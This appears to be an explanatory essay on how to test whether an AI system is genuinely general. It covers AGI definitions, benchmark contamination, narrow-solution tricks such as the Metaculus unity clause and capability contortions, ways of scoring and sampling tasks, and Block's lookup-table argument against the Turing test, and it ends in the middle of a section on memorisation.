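# Testing whether an AI system is genuinely general, and the rules that make such tests hard to game

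## What a test of general ability has to show

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches people across the whole range of mental tasks, or that can learn any of them. A program that beats every grandmaster at chess doesn't qualify if chess is all it can do. Computer scientists took up the term in the late 1990s and early 2000s because some of them thought their field had narrowed to single tasks such as games, Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute recalls in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*. Generality is different from strength. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Musser contrasts a pocket calculator, which is superhuman but narrow, with the first large language models (programs that learn from huge amounts of text and write text in reply), which were general but barely articulate.

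Researchers have proposed many tests of generality, but a determined developer could pass most of them with a system that isn't general. This became a practical problem in September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker NVIDIA, declared that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally thought so too. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) pointed out that neither gave a definition, a test or a threshold. There was no generally accepted test for them to cite.

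### Models, benchmarks and harnesses

The core of a modern AI system is a model, a very large set of numbers that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. A computer sets these numbers by adjusting them repeatedly until the outputs fit an enormous collection of examples, called the training data. For a language model, the training data includes much of the public internet.

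A benchmark is a set of problems with known answers that testers use to compare models. Many benchmarks are public, so their questions and answers can end up in the training data of later models. A private test set avoids this because its owners keep the tasks from the public and from developers.

A model on its own only produces outputs. The software around it, called the harness, gives it the task, keeps its memory and carries out its actions, such as mouse clicks or web searches. The same model can do much better in one harness than in another. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, argues for testing the whole system, including its built-in tools. Companies often don't disclose how the parts fit together, and a score for the model alone would be a poor measure of the product people use.

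### Three meanings of AGI, three kinds of test

One way to define AGI is to list what human minds can do and require a system to match it. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, ask for the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult", where versatility means breadth and proficiency means depth. Burnell and colleagues divide the mind into ten faculties, including perception, memory, reasoning and social cognition. Testing a system against such a list requires a long exam that covers every ability and that people also take. Burnell and colleagues want a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, given the same instructions and tools as the machine. For each faculty, they would report the share of those people the system beats. A system that scored above the median person on nine faculties but below on the tenth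 would probably struggle with some real work.

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", so the obvious test is to give a system a job. In the Turing-AGI Test, from *How to test for artificial general intelligence*, the system gets roughly what a remote worker has, a working computer without a webcam, and passes if it does a work task as well as a skilled person. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) describes a version from Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, in which an AI agent does a job without revealing what it is and passes if the employer hires it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that the charter leaves open which tasks qualify and how many of them make up "most". Testers also have to decide how much of the job to do themselves when they write the instructions. Hawkins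 (2025), in *Improving AGI Evaluation*, grades instructions by how much of the job they do for the system. A tester can point to a general domain and let the system find the problems, or can name the exact problem and list what the solution should contain, in which case a pass shows much less.

The third definition is about learning. François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI puzzle tests, defined intelligence in 2019 as "skill-acquisition efficiency". Suppose two programs reach the same strength at a new game, one after ten rounds and the other after ten million. By Chollet's definition, the first is more intelligent. ARC Prize, which now runs the tests, accordingly defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. A test of this ability has to use tasks the system has never seen and measure how much practice it needs. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) counts the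 moves a system makes in an unfamiliar game and compares them with the number people need.

The same system can count as general under one of these definitions but not under another. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) tested the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many mental tasks. It checked the claim against several families of definition, using evidence from 2024 and 2025. The claim held under a definition based on task performance, but failed under definitions based on a profile of abilities or on learning efficiency. Under economic definitions, it couldn't be decided without evidence that the systems were replacing workers. Aguilera Briones did all the scoring alone, and newer models have made the evidence out of date, so the particular verdicts matter less than the fact that they differed.

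Some researchers doubt that such tests have anything to measure. The psychologist Alison Gopnik told Scientific American that general intelligence doesn't exist, in machines or in people, because different problems need different abilities and some of these conflict. Young children, for example, learn fast and flexibly but plan badly. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) makes a similar argument against Chollet, who concedes that human cognition is general only in a limited sense. These are fair reasons not to treat generality as a single property that a system has or lacks. It is still useful to test how wide a range of tasks a system can learn, since people can plainly learn a far wider range than a chess program can.

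### From a pass to a verdict

Whichever definition a tester prefers, the step from a result to the word "general" has the same form:

- Premise 1: this system passed the test.
- Premise 2: under the test's rules, only a general system could pass.
- Conclusion: this system is general.

The argument is valid, so a sceptic who shares the tester's definition can reject the conclusion only by disputing one of the two premises.

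In the coffee test, which people often attribute to the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, a robot must enter a stranger's home and make coffee. A robot with a coffee maker built into its chest would pass, but that would show almost nothing about whether it was general. A commenter on *The problem with the current state of AGI definitions*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, quotes a version of the test that bans this as cheating. A robot could also pass if its maker got hold of the list of test homes, visited each one and recorded the right movements in advance. In both cases the robot made the coffee, so premise 1 is true. Premise 2, the claim that only a general system could have passed, is false, because a narrow solution was enough in the first case and memorised answers were enough in the second. Mitchell makes the same complaint about giving models the bar exam, which can't distinguish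 a model that repeats its training data from one with flexible ability.

Other tricks undermine premise 1, the claim that this system passed. A hidden operator may have steered the robot by radio, or the robot may have failed in nineteen homes before its maker filmed the twentieth. Outside tools can raise the same doubt without any deception. Burnell and colleagues imagine a system that can search the internet taking a test of memory for historical events. A perfect score would then measure its searching rather than its memory. If the rules forbid searching, the system didn't pass. If they allow it, the system did pass, and the problem is with premise 2, because the rules let a system succeed without relying on memory.

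It can be unclear which system has the abilities being claimed. Within days of Huang's and Brockman's statements, OpenAI announced a proof on the Navier–Stokes equations, a famous open problem about the motion of fluids. A stronger internal model produced the proof, and Astra then formalised and verified it. AGI Society observes that abilities spread over several systems are not necessarily abilities of Astra.

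Premise 1 is also hard for anyone but the developer to know, because it is a claim about an event that usually takes place on the developer's own computers. Unless somebody outside the company has checked, readers of the announcement don't know how many attempts there were, which model ran or whether a person stepped in. Burnell and colleagues therefore want an independent third party to audit both the tasks and the results.

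### Affirming the consequent

Roitblat (2025), in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, argues that testing for general intelligence rests on a logical mistake called affirming the consequent. The mistake is to reason that because a general system would pass a test, any system that passes must be general. A method that works only for that test can earn the same score. Roitblat gives the example of a puzzle benchmark for which human workers sort the possible puzzles in advance and label each with the rule that solves it. The model only reports the labels, so the workers have done the abstraction and reasoning.

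This criticism is right about many press releases, but it doesn't quite apply to the two-premise argument, where the conditional is reversed so that *only* a general system could pass. That argument is valid, but premise 2 is very demanding. Roitblat's example shows that this premise is never certain, because someone can always describe another way to pass.

A related problem arises even when nobody cheats. *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) borrows a point from the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who noticed that the same observations always fit more than one generalisation. A model that does well on a set of legal questions may be good at legal reasoning in general, or only at answering legal questions when the relevant text is supplied, or only at spotting patterns in questions from familiar sources. Every score on the test fits all three descriptions. They imply different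 results when a lawyer asks for a memo that depends on finding current law, but adding a thousand more test questions of the same type may not help tell them apart. In a real case Reynolds describes, vendors advertised legal research tools as free of hallucinations (invented facts or citations) because of how they had built them, and a later evaluation found hallucinations in more than 17% of queries.

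A tester can respond by aiming for high probability instead of certainty. Shieber (2008), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, does this for the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass as human in conversation. Shieber accepts critics' point that passing can't logically guarantee intelligence, but argues that a pass can still amount to statistical proof. Good rules also work by raising probability. Fresh tasks make memorised answers unlikely, varied tasks make it unlikely that a single trick covers them all, and repeated trials make luck unlikely. As it gets harder to pass without general ability, premise 2 becomes more probable. The bar is still high, because "this system is general" is a very abstract conclusion. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) draws on validity theory, the study of what test scores can support, to argue that more abstract conclusions need stronger conditions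 and give critics more places to undermine them.

### False passes and false failures

A false pass occurs when a system passes a test without having the ability the test is meant to show, as with the coffee maker in the chest. A false failure occurs when a system has the ability but fails because of the test's rules or set-up.

Rules against false passes can cause false failures. For example, testers could jam all radio signals around the house so that no hidden operator could steer the robot. But many robots depend on a model that runs on a distant server. Without a signal, such a robot would fail the test even if it could normally find the kitchen and work the machine.

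The software used to run a model during a test, called a harness, can also hide some of the model's ability. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra, at its highest effort setting, scored 62.7% in a harness where it had to write its own notes from turn to turn, and 98.6% in one that preserved its internal reasoning between turns. The lower score alone would have understated what the model could do.

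A little arithmetic shows what the trade is worth. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a system is general after it passes are

odds before the test × (chance that a general system passes ÷ chance that a non-general system passes).

Suppose, as a made-up example, that a system has a 10% chance of being general before it is tested. A loose test fails 10% of general systems and passes half of the others, so a pass raises the chance that the system is general to only about 17%. A strict test fails 30% of general systems but passes just 2% of the others, so a pass raises the chance to about 80%. The strict test is much better for anyone who wants to rely on a pass, even though it fails more general systems.

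Nobody knows the real values, and the chance of a false pass grows once a test becomes famous enough for developers to aim at it.

In a partly fictional conversation in the LessWrong post, one speaker asks a professor for a test that would make AGI unlikely if a system failed it, and would force everyone to say "that's an AGI" if the system passed. Such a test would produce hardly any false failures or false passes. The professor proposes that the AI should be able to replace people in more than half of all jobs. The other speaker objects that no human being who ever lived could do that, so the test would fail every general intelligence we know of. They part without settling on a test. One commenter disagrees with the objection, and says they could manage it with about three weeks of training per job, since many jobs are not hard to learn. Another answers that this is probably true of the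 jobs that half of all workers hold, but probably not of half the distinct occupations on an official list.

Most existing proposals treat either a pass or a failure as conclusive, but not both. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Turing held that doing well in conversation was enough to show thinking, but that doing badly did not show that a system couldn't think. Burnell and colleagues instead treat failure as conclusive. In their view, a system that lags behind people in even one of their ten faculties has clearly failed to match human generality, but a system in the 99th percentile on all ten would need further scrutiny before they drew any conclusion.

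## Passing a general test with many narrow solutions

Nickel-and-diming means passing a general test by adding a separate narrow solution for each thing the test contains. The coffee maker in the robot's chest is a simple example. If the testers add laundry to the test, its builders can bolt on a washing machine. The robot will pass again, but it will be no better at any chore the testers haven't thought of.

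Developers can do much the same with a language model, though the narrow fixes are not visible. In a 2024 talk, summarised in a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum post *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark* (2025), François Chollet complained that once a silly mistake becomes well known, companies fine-tune their models to avoid it, training them a little further on examples of the right behaviour. Rewording the question often still produces the same mistake. The model seems to reason better, but its developers have only fixed one specific failure, and Chollet doubts that such fixes could ever cover all of human reasoning.

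### A hundred programs and a dispatcher

Suppose a company lists a hundred tasks that a test of AGI might include and writes a separate program for each, such as playing chess, filling in tax forms or translating Portuguese. It puts the programs behind a single text box, with a dispatcher that sends each request to the right one. To a user, this looks like one system with a hundred abilities, and it will pass any test that stays within those tasks. But it can't help someone plan a funeral if that task wasn't on the list, because none of its programs handles the request.

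Few people would call this system general, but it is harder to say what disqualifies it. Having separate parts can't be the reason, because brains have them too. After surgery in 1953 removed most of Henry Molaison's hippocampus on both sides, he could no longer form lasting memories of events but could still hold a conversation and do crosswords. OpenAI's GPT-5 also contained a dispatcher, which sent easy questions to a fast model and harder ones to a slower model that reasoned for longer. A single network isn't necessarily general either. If a company trained one on the same hundred tasks, the network might learn a hundred skills that have little to do with each other.

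People can learn a new task using abilities they already have. Writing is only about five thousand years old, so no part of the brain evolved for reading, and children learn to read with areas that already handle vision and speech. In the company's system, each program handles only one task, so every new task requires another program. The system also can't combine its programs. Suppose a user asks how much tax is due on a house sale, and the contract is in Portuguese. One program can read the contract and another can calculate the tax, but nothing in the system can recognize that the question needs both.

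Modularity is a problem only when the system can't put its parts to new uses itself, so developers have to do the work for each new task. The same distinction applies if the company adds a program that writes other programs. If the system can now handle the funeral and many other unfamiliar tasks by writing the programs it needs, it is general in Chollet's sense. The original hundred programs are then just a convenience, and testers should choose tasks on which those programs are useless.

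Whether this counts as a false pass depends on how AGI is defined. Ten thousand narrow programs that did most of the world's paid work would arguably count as AGI under OpenAI's charter, at least until the work changed, but they would not meet a definition based on learning.

### The Metaculus rule that a system must be "unified"

Metaculus, a website where people forecast future events, has a well-known rule against nickel-and-diming. It belongs to the question *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), which a user listed as Anthony opened in January 2020. About 1,700 people have given forecasts. Under Metaculus's rules, one system has to do four things:

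- Reliably pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the silver Loebner Prize, an award for chatbots. Metaculus's administrators have read this as a test with well-informed judges who try to catch the machine out.
- Score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, in which the system works out what an ambiguous pronoun refers to. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big", for example, "it" has to be the trophy.
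- Match the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college admission exam, working from images of the pages.
- Learn the 1984 Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* and explore all 24 rooms, after the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play.

Two of the tasks limit how the system can be trained. Its training data must contain fewer than ten SAT exams, although other mathematics problems are allowed if they are "arguably distinct". The system is also limited to 100 hours of practice at *Montezuma's Revenge*, which rules out mastering the game by brute force. Go-Explore, a program built by researchers at Uber, mastered the game in 2018 but needed many times that much practice.

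The SAT limit can also cause a false failure. A model that has read much of the public internet has almost certainly seen more than ten SAT exams. It may understand all the mathematics and still break the rule.

Under the unity clause, the whole system should be able to explain its reasoning on an SAT problem, for instance, or describe its progress and name objects on the screen while it plays a video game. Metaculus adds that the system must "not simply be cobbled together as a set of sub-systems".

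A developer could meet the letter of this clause by combining four narrow programs, one per task, with a language model that receives the same inputs and a record of what each program did. When a judge asks about an SAT problem, the language model writes a plausible derivation that ends in the right answer. During the game, it reports that the player has picked up a key and is heading for the door. The language model had no part in solving the problem or playing the game, so its commentary doesn't explain how the programs did either.

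Judges could catch this by checking whether the system's talk and actions are connected. They could tell the system mid-game to leave the key alone, or ask it to announce its next three moves. If the narrator can't influence the player, the system will fail. A developer could respond by wiring the narrator to the controls, but that would start to unify the system.

A test that required every explanation to be true would be too strict, because people would fail it. The neuroscientists Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux studied a patient whose brain hemispheres had been surgically disconnected. They showed a snow scene to the hemisphere that couldn't speak and a chicken's claw to the one that could. The patient's left hand chose a picture of a shovel, to go with the snow. The patient, whose speaking hemisphere hadn't seen the snow, explained that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken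 shed.

The clause has a larger gap, which needs no narrator. It restricts how a system fits together but not its training, so a developer could add narrow solutions through training by fine-tuning one language model on all four tasks. The result would have no sub-systems, and it could talk about its own work. Soon after GPT-4 came out, the software designer Andy Matuschak considered something close to this. He was confident that a specially fine-tuned GPT-4 could meet every criterion except the Atari game, where the model was too slow. Nobody seems to have built such a system, but nobody has had much reason to, since Metaculus offers no prize for it.

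When somebody set up the betting market *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, the median forecast for this question on Metaculus was 18 October 2025. By October 2025 the median had moved to 17 October 2027. In June 2026 the question was still open, and the median was 23 June 2028, with a range from November 2026 to March 2032. The expected date had therefore moved more than two and a half years later while models improved enormously.

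The rules probably explain much of this. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, said in February 2026 that models had already met every criterion except the Atari game, according to Blockchain News (2026). The game may no longer be much of an obstacle. AGI Society notes that GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels in ARC-AGI-3's unfamiliar games. But no company gains much by keeping SAT exams out of its training data or timing its model on a game from 1984, so forecasters have to predict whether anyone will do these things.

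### Goertzel's argument about partial progress

Four tasks are very few. Ben Goertzel, a computer scientist who helped bring the term AGI into use, argued in around 2011 that the problem goes deeper than the length of the list. Goertzel's target was any fixed test meant to show that a project is part of the way to AGI. The argument runs roughly as follows:

- Premise 1: a test of partial progress has to be easier than full human-level generality, or nobody could pass it until the work was finished.
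- Premise 2: engineers can build a narrow system to pass any fixed test that is easier than that.
- Premise 3: a half-built general system will usually do worse on the test than the narrow one, because the parts of a general mind depend on each other and achieve little until most of them are in place. Goertzel called this dependence cognitive synergy.
- Conclusion: results on such tests don't track progress toward AGI.

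Premise 1 is true of tests with a pass mark. A tester can avoid it by setting the full test from the start and reporting partial scores, but this doesn't help much because engineers can then use narrow solutions to earn the easiest marks.

Good evidence supported Premise 2 at the time. Deep Blue had beaten the world chess champion in 1997, and Watson had won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. IBM built each system for its contest. But the premise depends heavily on the word "fixed", because engineers can design for a task only if they know about it in advance. The premise also leaves out cost. A narrow solution for one task may be cheap to build, but thousands of them may cost more than a general system.

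Later evidence has weakened Premise 3 more than the other premises, because partial generality evidently can show up in scores. On almost any view, early language models were incomplete general systems, which did a little of everything badly before later models did it well. A current model's scores are uneven but far from zero. AGI Society lists Astra at 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4 (research-level mathematics), 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 (desktop computer use), and 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 (command-line work).

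A weaker version of the conclusion still holds. If a system's score on a fixed test goes up, no one can tell from the score alone whether the system became more general or its developers tailored it to that test.

### Ten abilities from human psychology

A broad exam should at least take more work to pass with narrow solutions. Hendrycks and colleagues based theirs on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, psychologists' classification of human abilities, drawn from more than a century of data on which test scores correlate. The exam tests ten abilities, each worth 10% of the total, and 100% means AGI. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd contrasts this list of abilities with an earlier paper that vaguely required "a wide range" of tasks.

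| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens if you drop a glass bottle on concrete | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Find the warranty period in a document | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Solve problems in algebra and calculus | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Infer a hidden rule from examples | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Reverse a list after adding a number to it | 2% | 4% |
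| Long-term memory storage | Recall an address from earlier in the day | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses for a pencil, without inventing facts | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Pick the shape that matches a rotated one | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Transcribe speech, repeat a rhythm | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Read, write and react quickly | 3% | 3% |
| Total | | 27% | 57% |

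Hendrycks and colleagues say that they measure mental abilities rather than economically valuable know-how, and they leave out physical skills, so the total is not a forecast about jobs. It also doesn't describe current models, because their official page still gave only these two totals in August 2026, a year after GPT-5 came out.

The ten abilities break down into 47 narrower ones, such as geometry, planning and reaction time. The company with the dispatcher could build a narrow solution for each. A psychologist can learn a lot about a person from a few short puzzles because people who are good at one kind of mental task tend to be good at others. Nobody has shown that this correlation holds for a machine whose developers worked through the list of abilities one by one.

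Hendrycks and colleagues make their test harder to game by specifying kinds of task instead of publishing a fixed set of questions. Anyone can write new questions, so developers can't memorise the test, but they can still build a narrow solution for each kind of task.

### Capability contortions

Hendrycks and colleagues worry most about a different trick, the capability contortion, in which a system uses a strength in one area to hide a serious weakness in another. For example, GPT-5 could keep very long texts in its working memory, so it could appear to remember a user's preferences when it was only rereading them. A search tool can also hide a poor memory for facts. In nickel-and-diming, developers add a separate patch for every gap, whereas a contortion uses one strength to cover several. Both produce scores that overstate what the system can do outside the test.

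To expose contortions, Hendrycks and colleagues switch off outside tools when they test long-term memory. GPT-5 then scored zero.

Critics reply that this assumes a mind must be built like ours. In Vernor Vinge's novel *A Fire Upon the Deep*, a species called the Tines lives in packs of four or more. A single Tine is about as clever as a wolf, but the members of a pack think together through sound, and the pack is a person. An examiner who put each member in a soundproof room would conclude that the species wasn't intelligent. An AI system might likewise consist of parts that can do little alone, and testers who switched off one part would fail a system that is general when all its parts are running.

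The choice of what to switch off also looks arbitrary. Models often write out intermediate steps before they answer, which uses a strength in writing to make up for a weakness in reasoning. That fits the description of a contortion, but GPT-5 took the exam in a mode that allowed this.

The critics are right that if a system always works with its memory store attached, a zero for the system without it is little evidence about whether the whole thing is general. But Hendrycks and colleagues want to find out which human abilities the model itself has, and removing the store makes sense for that purpose. Their zero is best read as a diagnosis of what the model lacks without the store.

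### Testing what happens when something breaks

*From Checklists to Clusters* (Reynolds, 2025) offers a way to test a system's aids without banning them. Testers run the system with all its aids, then with the aids partly damaged, then with none. In a made-up example, two systems both start at 80% on retrieving facts. One falls to 70% when testers corrupt part of its database and to 65% when they remove it. The other falls to 45% and then to 20%. The database helps the first system do something it can already do, while the second has little ability of its own. As a rule of thumb, Reynolds treats an aid as genuine help if each step lowers the score by less than 20 percentage points, and as a contortion if damaging it lowers the score by more than 30.

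Reynolds would also repeat the exam after one, three and seven days, in fresh sessions, to see whether the system's pattern of strengths and weaknesses persists. This guards against borrowed memory but not against the dispatcher, because a chess program plays just as well after a week, and a hundred narrow programs would look just as stable.

Two of Reynolds's other proposals would do better. Testers could teach the system something new and check days later whether it remembers, or ask it to apply a skill outside its usual field, such as mathematical reasoning in literary analysis. Reynolds wants testers to pick these disturbances by lottery and publish the random seeds only afterwards, so developers can't prepare for particular ones.

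### How to combine the scores

The tester still has to combine the ten scores into one verdict. Reynolds objects to equal weights, partly because they let a system with no lasting memory make up for it with something like speed. As an illustration, Reynolds gives reasoning 14%, speed 6% and memory storage 7%, based mainly on how closely each ability correlates with general intelligence in people. Under the full set of weights, GPT-5's published scores come to about 64%, compared with 57% under equal weights. The total goes up because storage, where GPT-5 scored zero, now counts for less. Different weights don't solve the problem Reynolds raises, because a weighted average still lets strengths make up for a missing ability.

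A stricter method is to take the lowest of the ten scores, so that a system is only as general as its weakest ability. The geometric mean, the tenth root of the ten scores multiplied together, is a compromise. Take a system that scores 100% on nine abilities:

| Score on the tenth ability | Ordinary mean | Geometric mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| 1% | 90.1% | 63% | 1% |
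| 10% | 91% | 79% | 10% |
| 50% | 95% | 93% | 50% |

The ordinary mean gives the system 90% even though it lacks an entire ability, while the geometric mean and the minimum give it zero. All three are power means, which for scores x₁ to xₙ have the formula ((x₁ᵖ + … + xₙᵖ) ÷ n)^(1/p). Setting p to 1 gives the ordinary mean. The formula approaches the geometric mean as p approaches zero, and the minimum as p falls toward minus infinity. The choice of p determines how far a strength can make up for a weakness, and no theorem shows which p is right.

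The stricter methods, however, can produce false failures. A deaf person might score zero on auditory processing, and Molaison would have scored close to zero on memory storage. Under the minimum or the geometric mean, a zero on one ability would bring either person's whole score down to zero.

The geometric mean also rewards a token patch. A weak program that raises the tenth ability from 0% to 1% lifts the total from 0% to 63%. The minimum doesn't have this weakness, but it can't detect patches either. If the company writes a good program for the tenth ability, every method gives 100%, because these formulas penalise gaps and nickel-and-diming fills them.

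### Drawing the tasks at random

Testers can make a test harder to pass with narrow solutions by not letting the developer know which task families it will include. A task family is a group of tasks that one method can solve. Suppose a system has narrow solutions for 90% of a very large pool of families. If testers draw 20 families at random after the system is finished, the chance that it can handle all of them is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. With 50 families, the chance is about 0.5%.

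A general system will sometimes slip too. If it succeeds on 98% of families, it has only a 36% chance of a perfect result on 50. Testers can reduce these false failures by allowing a few misses and drawing more families:

| Families drawn | Misses allowed | Chance that the narrow system passes | Chance that the general system passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 12% | 67% |
| 50 | 0 | 0.5% | 36% |
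| 50 | 1 | 3% | 74% |
| 100 | 4 | 2% | 95% |

A test with a hundred families separates the two systems well, but telling them apart becomes much harder if the company covers 99% of families. Even with no misses allowed, testers would need about 300 families to reduce the chance that the company's system passes to 5%. Covering 99% of families would take an extraordinary amount of work, and the resulting system would be useful whether or not people called it general.

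Short lists do worse. According to AGI Society, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage listed ten very different tasks and proposed that success on at least eight would be strong evidence of generality. If testers drew ten ordinary families at random and used that pass mark, a system with 90% coverage would pass about 93% of the time. Marcus and Brundage rely instead on the difficulty and variety of their tasks, but their list is public, so developers can concentrate on the eight they find easiest.

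The arithmetic assumes a fair draw, which is difficult to arrange. If the pool leaks, the company can write a program for everything in it. If the people compiling the pool think mostly of school subjects and office work, the company will have thought of those too, and its programs will cover a much larger share of the pool than of what people can do. Testers also have to decide what counts as a single family. If they count chess openings, middlegames and endgames as three families, one narrow program gets credit for three. A long Turing test with hostile judges needs no pool, because the judges make up tasks as they go.

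### What if people are a bag of tricks too?

Human general intelligence may itself be just a very large stock of narrow skills. Marvin Minsky argued in *The Society of Mind* (1986) that a mind consists of many small processes, none of them intelligent alone. Experiments on expertise also suggest this. William Chase and Herbert Simon found in 1973 that a chess master who glances at a position from a real game can rebuild it far better than a beginner can. When the experimenters scattered the pieces at random, the master's advantage almost disappeared. The master had acquired a large store of familiar chess patterns rather than a better general memory.

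If this is right, the hundred programs work much as a person does, apart from their number, and it is unfair to disqualify a system for that. But people also add to their stock of solutions without an engineer. The chess master started with no patterns and learned them by playing. A test can therefore ignore what the system is made of and measure how its stock grows. Testers would count how much practice the system needs on a new family of tasks, as Chollet's definition suggests, and then check whether it needs less on a related family.

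The testers could also test combinations of skills. A hundred skills make 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three, far too many for a company to write a program for each. The question about the Portuguese contract tests one of the pairs. People handle most such combinations without special training, even if every skill involved is narrow. The company could improve its dispatcher so that it split requests into steps and passed results from one program to another. The system would then deserve a better score, because it would be doing work that its developers used to do. These tests are slower and more expensive than an ordinary benchmark, since the testers must first find out how well people do on each unusual combination.

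## Lookup tables, memorised answers and practice on look-alike tasks

A developer who knows what a test will ask can store the answers instead of writing a program for each kind of task. A lookup table pairs each possible question with a stored answer, and philosophers have argued for decades about what it would mean if one passed a Turing test.

### Block's machine

The philosopher Ned Block's 1981 paper *Psychologism and Behaviorism* describes how such a table might work. The table starts as a list of every conversation that two people could type in an hour. The list is enormous but finite, because English has a finite number of words and people type at a finite speed. A large team of programmers then keeps only the conversations in which the second speaker makes sense. To make the replies convincing, the team might imagine what one particular person would say, such as Block's Aunt Bertha.

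When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with it and prints the next line. When the judge replies, the machine finds a conversation that begins with those three lines and prints the fourth, and so on until the hour is up. Questions about the news wouldn't necessarily expose it, because the programmers could imitate a castaway who has had no news for twenty-five years.

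The machine would reply sensibly to anything the judge typed, but Block thinks it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun. The argument runs roughly as follows:

- Premise 1: if behaviour alone could prove intelligence, anything that was able to reply sensibly to whatever a judge said would be intelligent.
- Premise 2: the machine is able to do this.
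- Premise 3: the machine is not intelligent.
- Conclusion: behaviour alone can't prove intelligence. It also matters how a system produces the behaviour.

To support premise 3, Block imagines someone who plays two chess grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. Both games look brilliant, but the grandmasters are playing each other. Block claims only that looking up somebody else's replies doesn't count as intelligence. He accepts that Martians with brains very different from ours could be intelligent.

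In *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, the computer scientist Drew McDermott (2013) disputes premise 3. Suppose scientists had a program that modelled a human mind so well that we would call the program intelligent. Another program could, in principle, run it on every possible input and store the results in a table. Programmers already do this on a small scale when they replace a slow calculation with a table of its results. McDermott argues that the table would be an optimised version of the original program and would deserve the same credit, although it would stop working after an hour.

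The system will do nothing useful with a question that isn't in its lookup table. Testers need to know this, but they don't have to settle who deserves the credit for the answers in the table.

### The reply from size

Nobody could build Block's machine. Block estimates that an hour's test would take about a hundred sentences, which gives around 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations, while the observable universe contains only roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. Shieber used this difficulty to defend the Turing test.

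English text carries about one bit of information per character, or five bits per word. Each extra word therefore multiplies the number of things a judge might plausibly have typed by about 2⁵, or 32. The table needs a reply for each of them:

| Words from the judge | Replies the table needs |
|---|---|
| 10 | 10¹⁵ |
| 20 | 10³⁰ |
| 50 | 10⁷⁵ |
| 140 | 10²¹⁰ |

A large data centre could hold the first row. The second would need far more storage than people have ever built.

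To find an absolute limit, Shieber treats the whole observable universe as memory, with one bit in every region as small as physics allows. That gives about 10¹⁸⁴ bits, which Shieber generously rounds up to 10²⁰⁰. Since 10²⁰⁰ is about 2⁶⁷⁰, the table can cover only about 670 characters, or 140 words, which is less than a minute of speech. The result barely depends on the physics, because the limit grows with the logarithm of the storage. If the universe could hold 10¹²⁰⁰ bits, the table would still cover only about 800 words, or four minutes.

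Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*, lowered the limit further by accounting for the speed of light. A reply stored too far away can't reach the judge before the test ends, which brings the limit down to about 27 seconds. A ball of memory one mile in radius, with a realistic terabit in each cubic centimetre, could cover less than six seconds of conversation, enough time for a judge to say about nineteen words.

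The same arithmetic applies to language models. Suppose a model consists of a trillion 16-bit numbers. Even if each stored reply took up only one bit, the model would run out of room to store a reply to every question at a length of about nine words. If it gives sensible answers to whatever much longer questions it is asked, it can't be looking up complete answers.

In the reply from size, Shieber accepts that Block's machine is logically possible. Block says his argument needs only that possibility, because the argument is about what the word "intelligence" means. He also points out that adding "and without an astronomically large table" to the definition puts a condition on the system's insides, which is what behaviourists wanted to avoid. Shieber answers that a conversation can test this condition from outside, provided the machine is small enough to fit in the universe.

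The reply also rules out only complete tables, and a developer might instead combine a modest number of stored conversations with some tricks. Joseph Weizenbaum's 1966 chatbot ELIZA mostly turned people's remarks into questions, and it fooled some of them for a while.

For benchmarks, the most important limitation is that the judge must be free to ask anything. The lookup table grows exponentially because it must cover every possible question. If the questions are fixed, it needs only one entry per question, so a table for a 500-question benchmark would fit on a phone.

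### Three degrees of memorising

Contamination is the presence of test questions, answers or close copies in a system's training data. It is often accidental, because people post benchmark questions online and discuss the answers. A model can gain from this in three ways, each harder to detect than the last.

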